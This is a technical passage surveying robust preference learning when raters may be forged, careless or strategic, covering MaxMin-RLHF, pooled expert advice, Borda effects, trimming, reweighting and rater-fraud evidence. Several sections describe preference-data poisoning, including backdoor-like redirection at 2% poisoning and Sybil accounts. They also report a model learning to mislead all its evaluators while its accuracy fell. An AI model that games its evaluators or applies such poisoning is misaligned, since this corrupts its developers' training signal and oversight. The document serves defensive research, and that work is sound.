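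**Scale and cost.** Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, point out that if one reward model scores every answer below the others, it determines the max-min solution almost alone. They normalize each reward model before comparing them:

$$\tilde r_k(x,y) = r_k(x,y) - \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r_k(x,y')/\beta}\big]$$

Adding a constant to $r_k$ now has no effect. A short calculation, not given in the paper, shows that the subtracted term is the best value group $k$ could get from the training objective if the model were trained for that group alone. Maximizing the worst normalized value is therefore the same as minimizing the largest regret, where regret includes the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

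The solution needs no further reinforcement learning once each group has its own language model $\pi_k$. The combined model multiplies their probabilities:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \prod_k \pi_k(y\mid x)^{\lambda_k}$$

The weights $\lambda_k$ add up to 1, and an optimization that needs little compute finds them. Wang and colleagues tested this with three objectives: helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. With a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model, the combined model's lowest win rate against that model across the three objectives was 53.1%, compared with 46.1% for MaxMin-RLHF. With a weak penalty, the figures were 46.3% and 44.6%, so both methods lost to the starting model on their worst objective.

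Multiplying probabilities favors answers that every group accepts. With two equally weighted groups, an answer that both models give 1% of the time scores about 14 times as high as an answer that one model gives 50% of the time and the other 0.0001%. This suits principals looking for common ground, but a forged model can suppress an answer by giving it almost no probability. Normalization doesn't prevent this because it caps scores but sets no minimum.

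Even legitimate principals may misreport what they want. Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example for MaxMin-RLHF. Rater 1 cares only about the first of two features, while rater 2 gives each a weight of 1/2. Answer $a$ has 1/2 unit of each feature, and answer $b$ has 3/4 of a unit of the first and none of the second. If both raters are honest, $a$ wins because it is worth 1/2 to each, while $b$ is worth only 3/8 to rater 2. If rater 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, $a$ seems worthless to them, so the rule picks $b$ and rater 1's true reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

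One remedy is to take the median of the raters' estimated weights on each feature, with a pessimistic allowance for estimation error. Raters then have little to gain by lying, as long as the system can adjust each feature independently. But the median follows the majority, so it would not protect the genuine raters if most of the pool were forged.

### Letting each user learn from their own results

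All the rules so far produce one decision for everyone. If each decision affects only the user who makes it, the system doesn't have to resolve the disagreement. *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (Christiano, 2016) shows how users can pool what they learn in this situation, even if most of them are adversaries.

There are $N$ users and $M$ experts. Each expert is a source of advice and could be a different value model. In each round, one user picks an expert, perhaps at random, and then sees how well every expert's advice would have worked for them, measured as a loss between −1 and 1. The user can post these losses on a public board, where a dishonest user may post anything.

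A user working alone would have to search all $M$ experts for a good one. Many users with the same tastes could find one much faster together, but no one knows which users those are. One solution is to create a copy of each expert for every possible set of users, but with $N$ users there are $2^N$ sets.

Christiano reverses the problem and lets each expert learn which users to advise. The simplest version works as follows:

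1. Each expert has a weight that all users share, and a separate willingness to advise each user.
2. When a user's turn comes, the system picks an expert with probability proportional to weight times willingness.
3. After the user posts the losses, the system raises an expert's willingness to advise that user if the expert did better than the system's own choice, and lowers it if the expert did worse.
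4. It also updates each expert's shared weight, but only to the extent that the expert was willing to advise that user.

Suppose forgers report terrible losses for an expert that genuine users find excellent. The expert soon stops advising the forgers, and their reports no longer reduce its weight. If the forgers instead report small losses for a bad expert, its shared weight may rise, but it will advise each genuine user less as that user's own losses accumulate.

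An expert can lose weight even when there is no reason for it to stop advising. Suppose a user's losses from the expert are lower than the system's in half the rounds and higher by the same amount in the other half. The expert's weight is then multiplied by $1+\eta$ as often as by $1-\eta$, so each pair of better and worse rounds multiplies it by $1-\eta^2$. The full algorithm accounts for this loss of weight when it decides whether the expert should advise.

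The guarantee holds for every group $H$ of honest users at once, and the algorithm never has to know which group is meant. Let $H$ be a share $\alpha$ of the users, and suppose all users make $k$ decisions each. If $\alpha$ is below 1/2, the total loss of a typical member of $H$ exceeds that of the best single expert for the group by at most about

$$\sqrt{k\left(\frac{\log M}{|H|} + \log\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)}$$

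up to a constant factor and a much smaller term. The members share the cost of searching through the experts, so $\log M$ is divided by the size of the group. Each member also pays $\log(1/\alpha)$ for not knowing who the other members are. This is the price of choosing alone among $1/\alpha$ experts, and Christiano shows that it is unavoidable. If the population consists of $1/\alpha$ separate groups, a new user has to find out which one they belong to, even if everyone else's membership is public.

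The table gives the bounds for a million experts, 10,000 users and $\alpha = 0.1$, ignoring constants.

| How users learn | Term under the root, besides $k$ | Excess loss after 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Each user alone | $\log M = 13.8$ | 37 |
| Christiano's algorithm | $\log M/1{,}000 + \log 10 = 2.3$ | 15 |
| Pooling within a known group | $\log M/1{,}000 = 0.014$ | 1.2 |

To bring the average excess loss per decision down to 0.1, a user would need about 1,400 decisions alone and 230 with the algorithm. If the group were only 1% of the users, a user would need about 470 decisions with the algorithm.

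The symmetry argument still holds here, but it no longer causes a problem. Supporters of $r_A$ and supporters of $r_B$ each get advice that suits the candidate they support, so the system never has to decide which of them is genuine. Each user's own losses serve as verified judgments for that user. Several principals can also share the system. If the honest users form $g$ groups with different best experts, each group incurs the losses of its own search, and each user incurs a further loss of about $\log g$ in finding the right group.

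The algorithm assumes that users see the losses from every expert, including the ones they didn't follow, but someone who uses a language model normally sees only one answer. Christiano leaves open the case where users see only some of the losses, and expects results to get worse as the number of available actions grows. The algorithm also stores one number for each pair of expert and user, or 10 billion numbers in the example.

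### One decision for everyone

Using a separate model for each principal is impossible when one outcome binds everyone. A hospital can adapt the style of its explanations to each patient, but its last intensive-care bed can go to only one person. Such a decision also doesn't give each user a series of personal losses to learn from. If the decision happens only once, there are no later rounds in which to correct a mistake, so a guarantee about average losses over many rounds is of no use.

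Personal service also fails when one user's choice harms someone else. Christiano's bound includes only the losses of the user who makes the decision, so if a fraudster used the system to write letters to pensioners, it would leave out the pensioners' losses. The fraudster would report excellent results from convincing letters, and the system would learn to write better ones.

Many systems make both kinds of decision, and a designer can treat them separately. In the medical example, the system can give each patient the frank, cautious or brief explanation they prefer. The maximum dose it may recommend has to be the same for everyone, and there the worst-case rule is easier to defend. A planted candidate could force the limit down to zero, but the patient could still ask a doctor.

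## What preference training in use does with untrusted raters

Most developers who train on human preferences fit one reward model to all raters' judgments. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) calls this design standard for models that process both images and text, and notes that the annotations conflict.

How closely a company can check its raters depends on who they are. Language-model companies employ full-time annotators, whom they can monitor and test with questions that have known answers. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) points out that such tests don't suit the ordinary users who pick the better of two answers in ChatGPT. The company doesn't control what those users ask and can't make them judge the same pair twice. Test questions also catch careless raters more easily than careful ones with other aims, because a rater who wants to promote a product can still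 answer every test question correctly.

### A reward model counts votes

When raters differ in ways the reward model can't see, fitting it still merges their judgments by some rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which one. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a judgment but is missing from the model's input, such as who the rater was. They proved that a Bradley–Terry fit then ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. If $A$ is the set of answers and $p(a,b)$ is the share of raters who prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$, the Borda count of $a$ is its average share of the vote:

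$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} p(a,b)$$

The proof is short. At the best fit, a tiny change in the score $r(a)$ no longer changes the loss, which means that

$$\sum_{b} p(a,b) = \sum_{b}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

The left side is the total vote for $a$, and the right side is the total the model predicts. The right side rises with $r(a)$, so an answer with a higher score always has a higher vote total. The full proof adds a small penalty on large scores, which doesn't affect the order. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a model that can give any answer any score, and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs. In the example with three styles of medical answer, all three Borda counts are equal, which is why the fit was a tie.

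An answer's Borda count depends on where each rater ranks it, not on how strongly the rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot for college applicants, most of them from high-income families, that asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. Suppose seeing the information lowers value by 1 unit for each of the 80% who don't need it and raises it by 20 units for each of the other 20%. Showing it adds 3.2 units per user on average, but 80% of users prefer not to see it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

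The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. Suppose 51 of 100 raters rank frank answers first, cautious answers second and brief answers last, while the other 49 rank cautious first, frank second and brief last. Each type's score is the total votes it gets in its comparisons with the other two, so frank wins with $51 + 100 = 151$ to cautious's $49 + 100 = 149$. If three of the 49 pretend to like frank answers least, frank loses three votes against brief and falls to 148, so cautious wins. Impostors can do the same, and in a close vote they need only a few accounts.

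### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer instead of one number. In one version, each answer $a$ has a mean $\mu_a$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_a$, and the probability that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version gives each answer a probability for each of several fixed scores. If raters disagree about an answer because of something the model can't see, its distribution stays wide however much data there is.

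They tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. Raters judged half of its pairs by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful, and the reward model wasn't told which standard applied. With only one half of the data, the answers themselves explained 89% or 77% of the variation in scores, depending on the half. With both halves together, they explained 53%, so the method can detect that a dataset mixes different standards.

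The next test used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one, and how often it agreed with raters about which of two ordinary answers was more helpful.

| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
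| Single score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution over fixed scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Same, using the lowest 1% of the distribution | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Scoring each answer by the lower tail of its distribution roughly halved the failures of the pooled single-score model but lowered accuracy by two points. This method is a form of the worst-case rule and has the same weakness, since a bloc of impostors can give any answer a bad lower tail by voting against it.

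A set of distributions is also less useful than a list of value models. It records that some raters would score answer $a$ low and some would score answer $b$ low, but not whether these are the same raters. A verified judgment therefore can't identify one coherent set of values from it.

*SHALA-LLM* (2026) also keeps the disagreement by training a language model to match the whole distribution of annotators' labels instead of the majority label. It gives the most disputed examples the most weight. That protects minority views when every annotator is sincere, but it would let impostors increase an example's influence by disputing it.

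### Weighting, inverting and discarding

Other methods return a single model but are designed to limit the influence of bad judgments. Whether they can work when genuine raters are a minority depends on how they distinguish good judgments from bad ones.

Hosseini and colleagues fit a signed trust weight, positive or negative, for each expert. They start with equal trust in everyone and a reward of zero everywhere, so the majority sets the direction of the first update. After that, experts who agree with the emerging reward gain trust, and those who consistently contradict it end up with negative trust.

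In the main robot tests, one expert in four always gave the reverse of the right answer. On a task where a simulated arm sweeps an object into a hole, signed trust succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a robot trained on the true reward. The best rival method succeeded about half as often as signed trust, and ordinary training on the pooled comparisons almost never succeeded. A consistent liar can be more useful than an expert who answers at random. With two reliable experts out of five and only 500 comparisons, a simulated walker scored 533 when the other three were one liar and two random experts, but 263 when all three were random.

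In synthetic tests where three of the four experts were hostile, the method chose the wrong sign in all 200 runs. With the wrong sign, it reverses every judgment from the one genuine expert, which is worse than ignoring that expert. Hosseini and colleagues suggest using outside evidence to choose the sign, but leave that to future work.

**Attentiveness.** Cai and Li look for careless users instead of hostile ones. They show each user answers from two different language models, one stronger than the other, and count how often the user prefers the stronger one. If $\mu$ is the rate at which a fully attentive population would prefer it, user $j$ does so with probability

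$$\frac12 + \eta_j\left(\mu - \frac12\right)$$

where the attentiveness $\eta_j$ is 1 for a careful user and 0 for one who clicks at random. With $\mu = 0.74$ and 50 comparisons, a careful user should pick the stronger model about 37 times and a random one about 25 times, give or take 3.5.

The users' choices alone can't separate $\mu$ from $\eta_j$. For example, a fully attentive user when $\mu = 0.6$ behaves exactly like a user with $\eta_j = 0.2$ when $\mu = 1$. Cai and Li therefore suggest estimating $\mu$ from a few dozen comparisons labeled by experts, which act as verified judgments.

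Their tests simulated 400 users. In one population, a fifth of the users chose mostly at random, with $\eta_j = 0.2$. Discarding the least attentive fifth before training raised the new model's win rate against the original from 63% to 67% on one set of prompts and from 67% to 73% on another. When both answers came from the same model, $\mu$ was 0.5 and filtering brought no improvement.

Because the reference comes from experts, this method can work even if most users are careless, but it detects bad users only if they are careless. A forger who prefers the stronger model on most subjects would pass as attentive, while someone who sincerely likes the weaker model's style would look careless and lose their influence.

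*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes trimming the training pairs that could do the most harm if their labels were reversed. The method applies to direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the language model to favor preferred answers over rejected ones. For simple models, reversing the label on pair $i$ always shifts that pair's contribution to the training update by the same amount, $\beta v_i$, where $v_i$ is the difference between the two answers' features and $\beta$ is a fixed setting. The developer can therefore calculate how much harm each reversal could do without knowing which labels are false. The method removes the $K$ pairs with the largest possible effect, and a softer version keeps them but gives them less weight.

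The main test used 160,000 pairs, with 30% of the labels reversed, and measured how far the trained model diverged from one trained on correct labels. When the false labels were on the pairs that could affect the model most, trimming reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. This is the most favorable case, because trimming removes exactly those pairs. Against an attack aimed at a particular outcome, trimming combined with a penalty on large changes gave a divergence of 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone. With fewer false labels, the loss of good data could outweigh the benefit of trimming.

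The guarantee requires $K$ to be at least the number of false labels. If more than half the labels may be false, the developer has to remove more than half the pairs, and every label on the remaining pairs could still be false. The method doesn't use information about who made each judgment, so it cannot recover the judgments of a coherent minority of raters.

**Cleaning by fit.** Some methods use the reward model to find bad labels in its own training data. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) sorts pairs by whether the model fits them easily during training, as it does most of them, keeps getting them wrong, or wavers. Training only on the easy pairs produced a better language model. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) took the tenth of pairs in which the preferred answer scored lowest relative to the rejected one and judged most of those labels to be wrong. Reversing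 them improved the reward model. Both methods start from a model fitted to the pool, so a pair looks wrong if it contradicts the pool's prevailing view. If 30% of raters were genuine and the other 70% agreed with each other, both methods would tend to throw out or reverse the genuine judgments.

**A trusted target.** Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, use verified judgments as the reference instead. They give every pair in a large pool a weight of 1 and train a reward model. They then calculate how slightly increasing each pair's weight would have changed the model's loss on a small trusted set, adjust the weights accordingly, and repeat. Weights cannot fall below zero, so the method can ignore a pair but cannot reverse its preference.

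The pool contained 155,577 comparisons from Arena, a website where the public compares AI systems. With equal weights, the reward model's loss on trusted questions about science, mathematics and coding was 0.663, barely better than the 0.693 of a model that scores all answers equally. Learned weights lowered it to 0.557. The researchers also mixed ordinary comparisons, in varying proportions, with 10,000 that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversaries. The flagged data did the most harm when there were few ordinary comparisons, and learned weights restored the lost performance in almost every case.

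This method does not require most raters to be genuine. In a simplified linear problem where half the pool has wrong labels, Driss and colleagues prove that the subset with the lowest loss on the trusted set almost never includes a wrong label, provided that the errors and the pool are large. However, the method needs a larger trusted set than choosing from a finished list of candidates does. The bot experiment used 3,000 trusted pairs, and other tests used 250 to set the weights, while 77 error-free answers were enough to choose among 20 candidates in the earlier example. The method also returns only one model, so a developer with several principals would have to collect a trusted set and learn new weights for each.

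### How small a share does harm

The main tests of signed trust and trimming used 25% and 30% bad data, but much smaller shares can change a model. The PoisonBench benchmark measures how false preference data affects language models. According to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), its tests showed a log-linear relation between the share of poisoned pairs and their effect, and a small rise in the share could change the outputs disproportionately. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that larger models are not inherently more resilient and often generalize the poisoned behavior more strongly.

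*DPOison-VL* (2026) redirected models that read both images and text by poisoning as little as 2% of the preference data. The models still behaved correctly on clean images, and their scores on general tests barely moved. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in reward models, where changing a small part of the safety data substantially lowered safety scores but hardly affected scores on ordinary chat. Removing a small number of suspect pairs raised the safety scores.

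A model can learn a false preference without fully reflecting it in the answers it writes. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), researchers poisoned 10% of the preference pairs, and the preference the models learned carried over only partly to their answers to new prompts. The researchers suggest that this may be because DPO trains a model to rank one answer above another, which doesn't necessarily make the model likely to write the higher-ranked answer.

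These findings are compatible with the theorem that a single answer suffices when 51% of the data is genuine. That theorem is about estimating a mean with an algorithm designed to resist bad data, and ordinary preference training isn't designed to do that. The theorem's error measure also covers the whole problem, and a model can be right on average but wrong on one subject. If poisoned pairs make up 2% of a dataset but most of the pairs on that subject, the genuine fraction there is below one half.

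### Why an ensemble is not a list

An ensemble of reward models looks much like a list of candidates. The developer trains several reward models, then averages their scores or lowers the scores of answers they disagree on. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews versions that use fewer computing resources, such as one shared network with several small output heads, and notes that ensembles often still take more resources to train or run than a single model.

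The reward models in an ensemble usually learn from the same pool of votes. Random differences in training make them disagree where data are scarce, but with plenty of data they all approach the same Borda ranking. In the earlier example, where 49 of 100 raters always picked the wrong answer, a thousand reward models fitted accurately to the votes would all rank the right answer below the wrong one.

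Training each model in an ensemble on a random group of raters hardly helps. If 30% of a large pool is genuine, a random group of 101 raters has a genuine majority only about once in 77,000 draws. List-decodable learning avoids this problem by fitting candidate models to raters who agree with one another, so a minority can have its own candidate on the list.

According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), the loss from relying on an ensemble of $n$ reward models shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ if the models' errors average out to zero, but if the models share a bias, adding more of them leads to a language model trained for the biased average. Ensembles are therefore a reasonable defense against random error but a poor one against a corrupted pool.

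*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement within the ensemble reveals only errors that differ between members, not errors they share. If the agree-or-defer rule used a corrupted ensemble as its list, it could therefore take a bad action without asking anybody.

Shared errors can arise without any adversary. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics problems, using the judgments of several evaluator models as the reward, without an answer key. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training the language model learned to answer in ways that misled all the evaluators, and accuracy fell while their scores kept rising. Accuracy had fallen in the same way with a single evaluator.

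### Candidates trained to differ

A developer can also train the members of an ensemble to disagree. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) does this for data that fit more than one rule. For example, if the better answer in every labeled pair is also the longer one, a rule that rewards quality and a rule that rewards length fit the labels equally well. The method first trains several heads that all fit the labels but give different predictions on unlabeled examples, such as pairs in which the better answer is shorter. It then uses a few new labels to choose among the heads.

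This resembles producing a list of candidates and then using a few verified judgments to choose among them, but it requires every head to fit the original labels, which it assumes are correct and merely ambiguous. If 70% of the labels came from impostors, a head with the genuine supervisor's values would fit badly, and training would push it away from those values. List-decodable methods allow each candidate to fit only a share $\alpha$ of the data.

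The reward model of Lee and colleagues comes closer to a list of candidates with a trusted judge. It has 100 heads, which gain or lose weight according to a few labeled pairs. Keeping many candidates can add little to a model's size, since the heads added about 550,000 parameters to a model with 2 billion, an increase of 0.03%. It is harder to make sure that one of the candidates is good. The table gives accuracy on helpfulness and harmlessness pairs.

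| Reward model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained further on helpfulness pairs | 73.0% | 32.6% |
| Trained further on harmlessness pairs | 32.1% | 73.3% |
| 100 heads, equal weights | 66.3% | 50.9% |
| 100 heads, reweighted for helpfulness | 68.4% | 51.2% |
| 100 heads, reweighted for harmlessness | 64.2% | 57.7% |

The two standards conflict so strongly that a model trained for one does worse than chance on the other. Reweighting the heads for harmlessness raised accuracy by about 7 points, while further training on harmlessness pairs brought it to 22 points above the equally weighted heads. Either none of the heads was close to what the harmlessness raters wanted, or one was and the reweighting failed to find it. A list-decodable guarantee would rule out the first possibility, but it would require knowing which judgments came from the same rater.

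Other systems keep many reward models to ask better questions. The system in Zhou and Biyik's *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) maintains a probability distribution over a neural network's weights, restricted to a few directions to speed up the calculation. It samples reward models from this distribution, asks for the comparison expected to reveal most about which of them is right, and updates the distribution after each reply. On simulated control tasks, it needed no more comparisons than an ensemble and ran much faster.

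However, the distribution represents uncertainty about one trustworthy annotator. A false reply shifts it just as a true one would, so every reply has to be a verified judgment. The benefit of choosing questions by disagreement is also less certain for language models. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites Gleave and Irving (2022), who found that choosing comparisons with an ensemble of language reward models worked no better than choosing them at random.

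A developer could get candidates that differ in substance by grouping raters and fitting a separate reward model to each group, as MaxMin-RLHF does. The developer could then use a few verified pairs to choose among those models instead of among randomly varied heads. This would bring practice closer to the theory, although MaxMin-RLHF's grouping method has no guarantee against raters who try to manipulate it.

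## Which assumptions of the theory fail for value models

A developer who replaces the usual reward model with a list-decodable method still depends on the conditions in its theorems. The developer must know a lower bound on the fraction of raters who are genuine. Each batch must come from a different person, and the genuine raters must err independently and represent the supervisor fairly. The value model must be a weighted sum of features. Real pools of raters violate most of these conditions, often without any adversary. Even when the conditions hold, the theorems guarantee only that some candidate is close to the right one, while a system acts on whichever option its candidate ranks highest.

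### Setting α without being able to measure it

When most raters are genuine, the developer hardly needs to know how many there are. *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) gives a general way to convert an estimator that needs a tight upper bound on the corrupt share of the data into one that is about as accurate without any bound. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) tested estimators on data that was 20% corrupt while varying the assumed share from 1% to 46%. Most of them performed almost identically across that range.

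When genuine raters are a minority, the choice of $\alpha$ matters, but it can't be determined from the data. Setting $\alpha$ too high can exclude the genuine group's values. With $\alpha = 0.3$, 1,000 raters and a slack of 1/2, the algorithm of Charikar and colleagues lists a candidate only if at least 150 raters' parameters lie near it. If only 100 raters are genuine, their values may be missing, and the designer can't tell this from the list.

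Verified judgments can reveal the gap. If a candidate misorders 10% of pairs, it has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting 15 or more wrong in a random sample of 50 comparisons verified without error. If every candidate gets that many wrong, the designer should lower α and rebuild the list.

Setting α too low is safer but reduces accuracy. Suppose 20% of the raters are genuine but the designer assumes only 2% are. The shortest safe list grows from 5 entries to 50, and the error bound for means grows about 4.5 times. Each rater would have to answer 20 times as many questions to restore the original accuracy.

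The pruning method of Dmitriev and colleagues avoids most of this loss of accuracy. Ignoring constants, its first list would have about 2,500 entries in this example, and pruning would cut it to about 41. A low guess therefore mainly makes the list longer, and a longer list requires only a few more verified judgments. A designer who has some verified judgments is thus better off guessing low.

Ordinary screening is a poor guide to how low the share of sincere respondents is, because different methods give very different results. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) compared three ways of finding insincere respondents among 11,114 people who took an online survey for rewards. Trap questions, such as whether the respondent had visited the International Space Station, flagged 18%. A commercial screening service flagged nearly half. Matching names and addresses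 to a national voter file left 64% unmatched.

If we treat these results as estimates of the fraction of respondents who were genuine, we get 0.82, 0.52 and 0.36, so they don't settle whether genuine respondents were a majority. None is a proper estimate, because each method also removes genuine respondents, and Mercer notes that nobody can directly measure how many.

The genuine fraction also varies within one pool. The trap questions flagged people who said they were Hispanic 22 percentage points more often than non-Hispanic White respondents. Mercer attributes this to insincere respondents falsely claiming to belong to certain groups, and Pew Research Center suggests they choose groups that researchers are eager to recruit. A small principal whose views a developer is eager to include could attract impostors for the same reason.

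### One adversary with many accounts

In the theorems, α is the fraction of accounts that are genuine, so an adversary can lower it by opening more accounts. Suppose 300 of 1,000 raters are genuine and an adversary opens another 2,000 accounts. α falls from 0.3 to 0.1, and the 2,700 other accounts are enough to form nine forged blocs as large as the genuine one. The error bound for means roughly doubles. Grouping each rater's judgments into a batch doesn't prevent this, because one person with 2,000 accounts supplies 2,000 batches.

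If the designer has a reliable estimate of the number of genuine raters, the threshold can be a number instead of a share. A rule that lists every coherent bloc of 300 accounts keeps the genuine candidate however many accounts the adversary adds, although the list still grows and the estimates still get worse.

People already trade survey accounts. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that the researcher Litman found Facebook posts offering worker IDs for Amazon's crowdsourcing site. Litman also found that many apparent bots were people abroad who spoke little English.

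Language models could make each account much cheaper to run. In Euronews' *AI poses ‘existential threat’ to polling, mimicking human responses almost perfectly* (2025), Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College warns that the models can imitate people, evade detection and easily bias a survey's results. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that Westwood and others overstate the danger. One member of Rothschild's group works for Prolific, which recruits survey participants, and another used to advise the company.

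The best measurement so far suggests that AI use is rare on at least one good platform. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to 712,930 survey submissions. Although 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT on a survey at least once, only 1% of the submissions showed signs of its use, and the rate did not rise in over three years. Five percent of the workers made 64% of the assisted submissions.

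These figures describe people who sometimes ask a chatbot for help, not an adversary who runs thousands of accounts. They also leave out other AI services, which most of the workers used too. Sehgal and colleagues cite a separate estimate that fully automated agents make up at most 1% of respondents on most platforms, but neither that estimate nor these figures limit what a determined attacker could do. Workers were almost always paid for assisted submissions, including in all 60 cases where the instructions visibly banned AI and Prolific's records showed a payment decision. Half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers. Prolific's AI detector doesn't check answers of this kind, which include comparisons between two responses.

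Detection is hardest when an agent plays a consistent character. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) had language models imitate particular respondents across whole surveys. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a random AI respondent as more suspicious than a random human, so guessing would score 0.5. The best existing detector for each setting averaged only 0.61.

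Their own method averaged 0.75. It compares each respondent with five known humans, looking for signs such as answers that are all about the same length. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of humans, it caught 28% of the AI respondents. In a pool of 300 humans and 700 AI respondents, removing everyone it flagged would raise α only from 0.30 to 0.36. The method also needs several written answers from each respondent, so a developer who collects only clicks would have to ask raters to explain some of their choices.

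A stronger defense is to make each rater prove that they are a person with no other account. The company World offers such a proof, but users still have to visit an Orb, a device that scans their eyes (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, 2026). *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World now offers banks similar tools to counter fraud.

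If each rater had to prove they were one person, the adversary in the example would need 2,000 willing people instead of 2,000 accounts. Those people could still sell access to their accounts, as survey workers do, or click whatever they are paid to click. Proof that a rater is one person also doesn't show that the person speaks for the supervisor.

Asking respondents to identify themselves can even make the pool worse. In Mercer's survey, one sign of insincerity was answering yes to at least 10 of 15 questions, most of which few people could truthfully answer that way. Before any screening, 7% of respondents did this, compared with 12% of those whom Pew matched to the voter file. Many careful people had declined to give their names and addresses, while some insincere respondents gave details that matched, though perhaps not their own. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online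 survey data?*, Natalia Pinzón, who studies the integrity of survey data, likewise says the challenge is broader than chatbots and includes coordinated human fraud.

### Mistakes that genuine raters share

Charikar and colleagues assume that the genuine data are independent draws from one distribution. Independence lets errors cancel. Suppose each genuine rater picks the worse answer 30% of the time. If they err independently, a majority of 101 raters has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong on a given pair. But if they all err on the same 30% of pairs, perhaps because they mistake a confident tone for accuracy, the majority is wrong on 30% of pairs however many raters there are.

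Even weakly correlated errors limit how much additional raters help. If the errors of any two genuine raters have a correlation of 0.1, a million raters estimate a mean no more accurately than ten independent raters.

The theorem's measure of disagreement, $S$, does not detect an error that all genuine raters share. It compares those raters with their own average, so the shared error cancels out, and the algorithm returns an accurate estimate of values that contain the error.

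Chatbots are a new source of errors shared among raters. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* compared answers that people wrote before ChatGPT with answers from language models, and found the models' answers more alike and more positive. Sehgal and colleagues found that 55% of AI-assisted submissions used AI for a subjective response, such as an attitude, preference or evaluation. A rater can therefore belong to the supervisor's group and still submit a chatbot's opinion. At 1% of submissions, the effect on a value model would usually be small, but it would grow if raters used the same chatbot for the hardest comparisons.

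Verified judgments correct a shared mistake only if the supervisor doesn't make it too. A doctor who judges two answers at a glance may be as impressed by a confident tone as everyone else, and would confirm the wrong candidate. The designer should let the supervisor look up the facts before judging.

That helps only if a better candidate is on the list. The designer can add one by having some genuine raters work under conditions that remove the suspected mistake, for example with an expert's notes on each answer's factual errors. If these raters make up at least a fraction α of the pool, their corrected values qualify for their own entry.

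### Honest judgments from a skewed selection

The theorems also assume that the genuine judgments are a fair sample of what the genuine group thinks. Whoever decides which rater judges which item can break this assumption even if no judgment is false. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) tested how much assignment alone can skew the sample.

The researchers used DICES, a dataset in which 104 people had each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. A simulated collector saw everyone's judgments of 100 conversations and predicted how each person would judge 104 others. It then assigned each person three of those 104 to maximize the predicted number of "unsafe" verdicts, while still giving each conversation three judges and the required mix of genders. The researchers trained a language model on the real judgments of the people assigned and tested it on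 the remaining 146 conversations.

In one split of the data, the model flagged 72.37% of the test conversations as unsafe, compared with 15.64% when the assignment ignored past judgments. In another split, the figures were 5.02% and 0%. The table gives the change relative to six other assignments that ignored past judgments. Its last two rows come from a larger version of DICES with 144 people.

| Test | Change in share flagged unsafe (percentage points) | 95% interval |
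|---|---|---|
| First split | +63.1 | 48.5 to 76.7 |
| Second split | +5.0 | 0.1 to 12.7 |
| Larger dataset, 3 judgments per person | +8.9 | 5.0 to 13.1 |
| Larger dataset, 9 judgments per person | +6.1 | −2.6 to 14.1 |

The first split is clearly unusual, and each row is based on only two or three training runs. With a different language model, the changes on the two splits were 37.0 and 2.4 points, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

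The collector gains by assigning people to the subjects on which they are stricter than they usually are. If Alice is strict about health and Bob about politics, giving Alice the health question and Bob the political one produces two "unsafe" verdicts, while the opposite assignment might produce none. The collector doesn't gain by favoring people who call everything unsafe, because everyone's workload is fixed.

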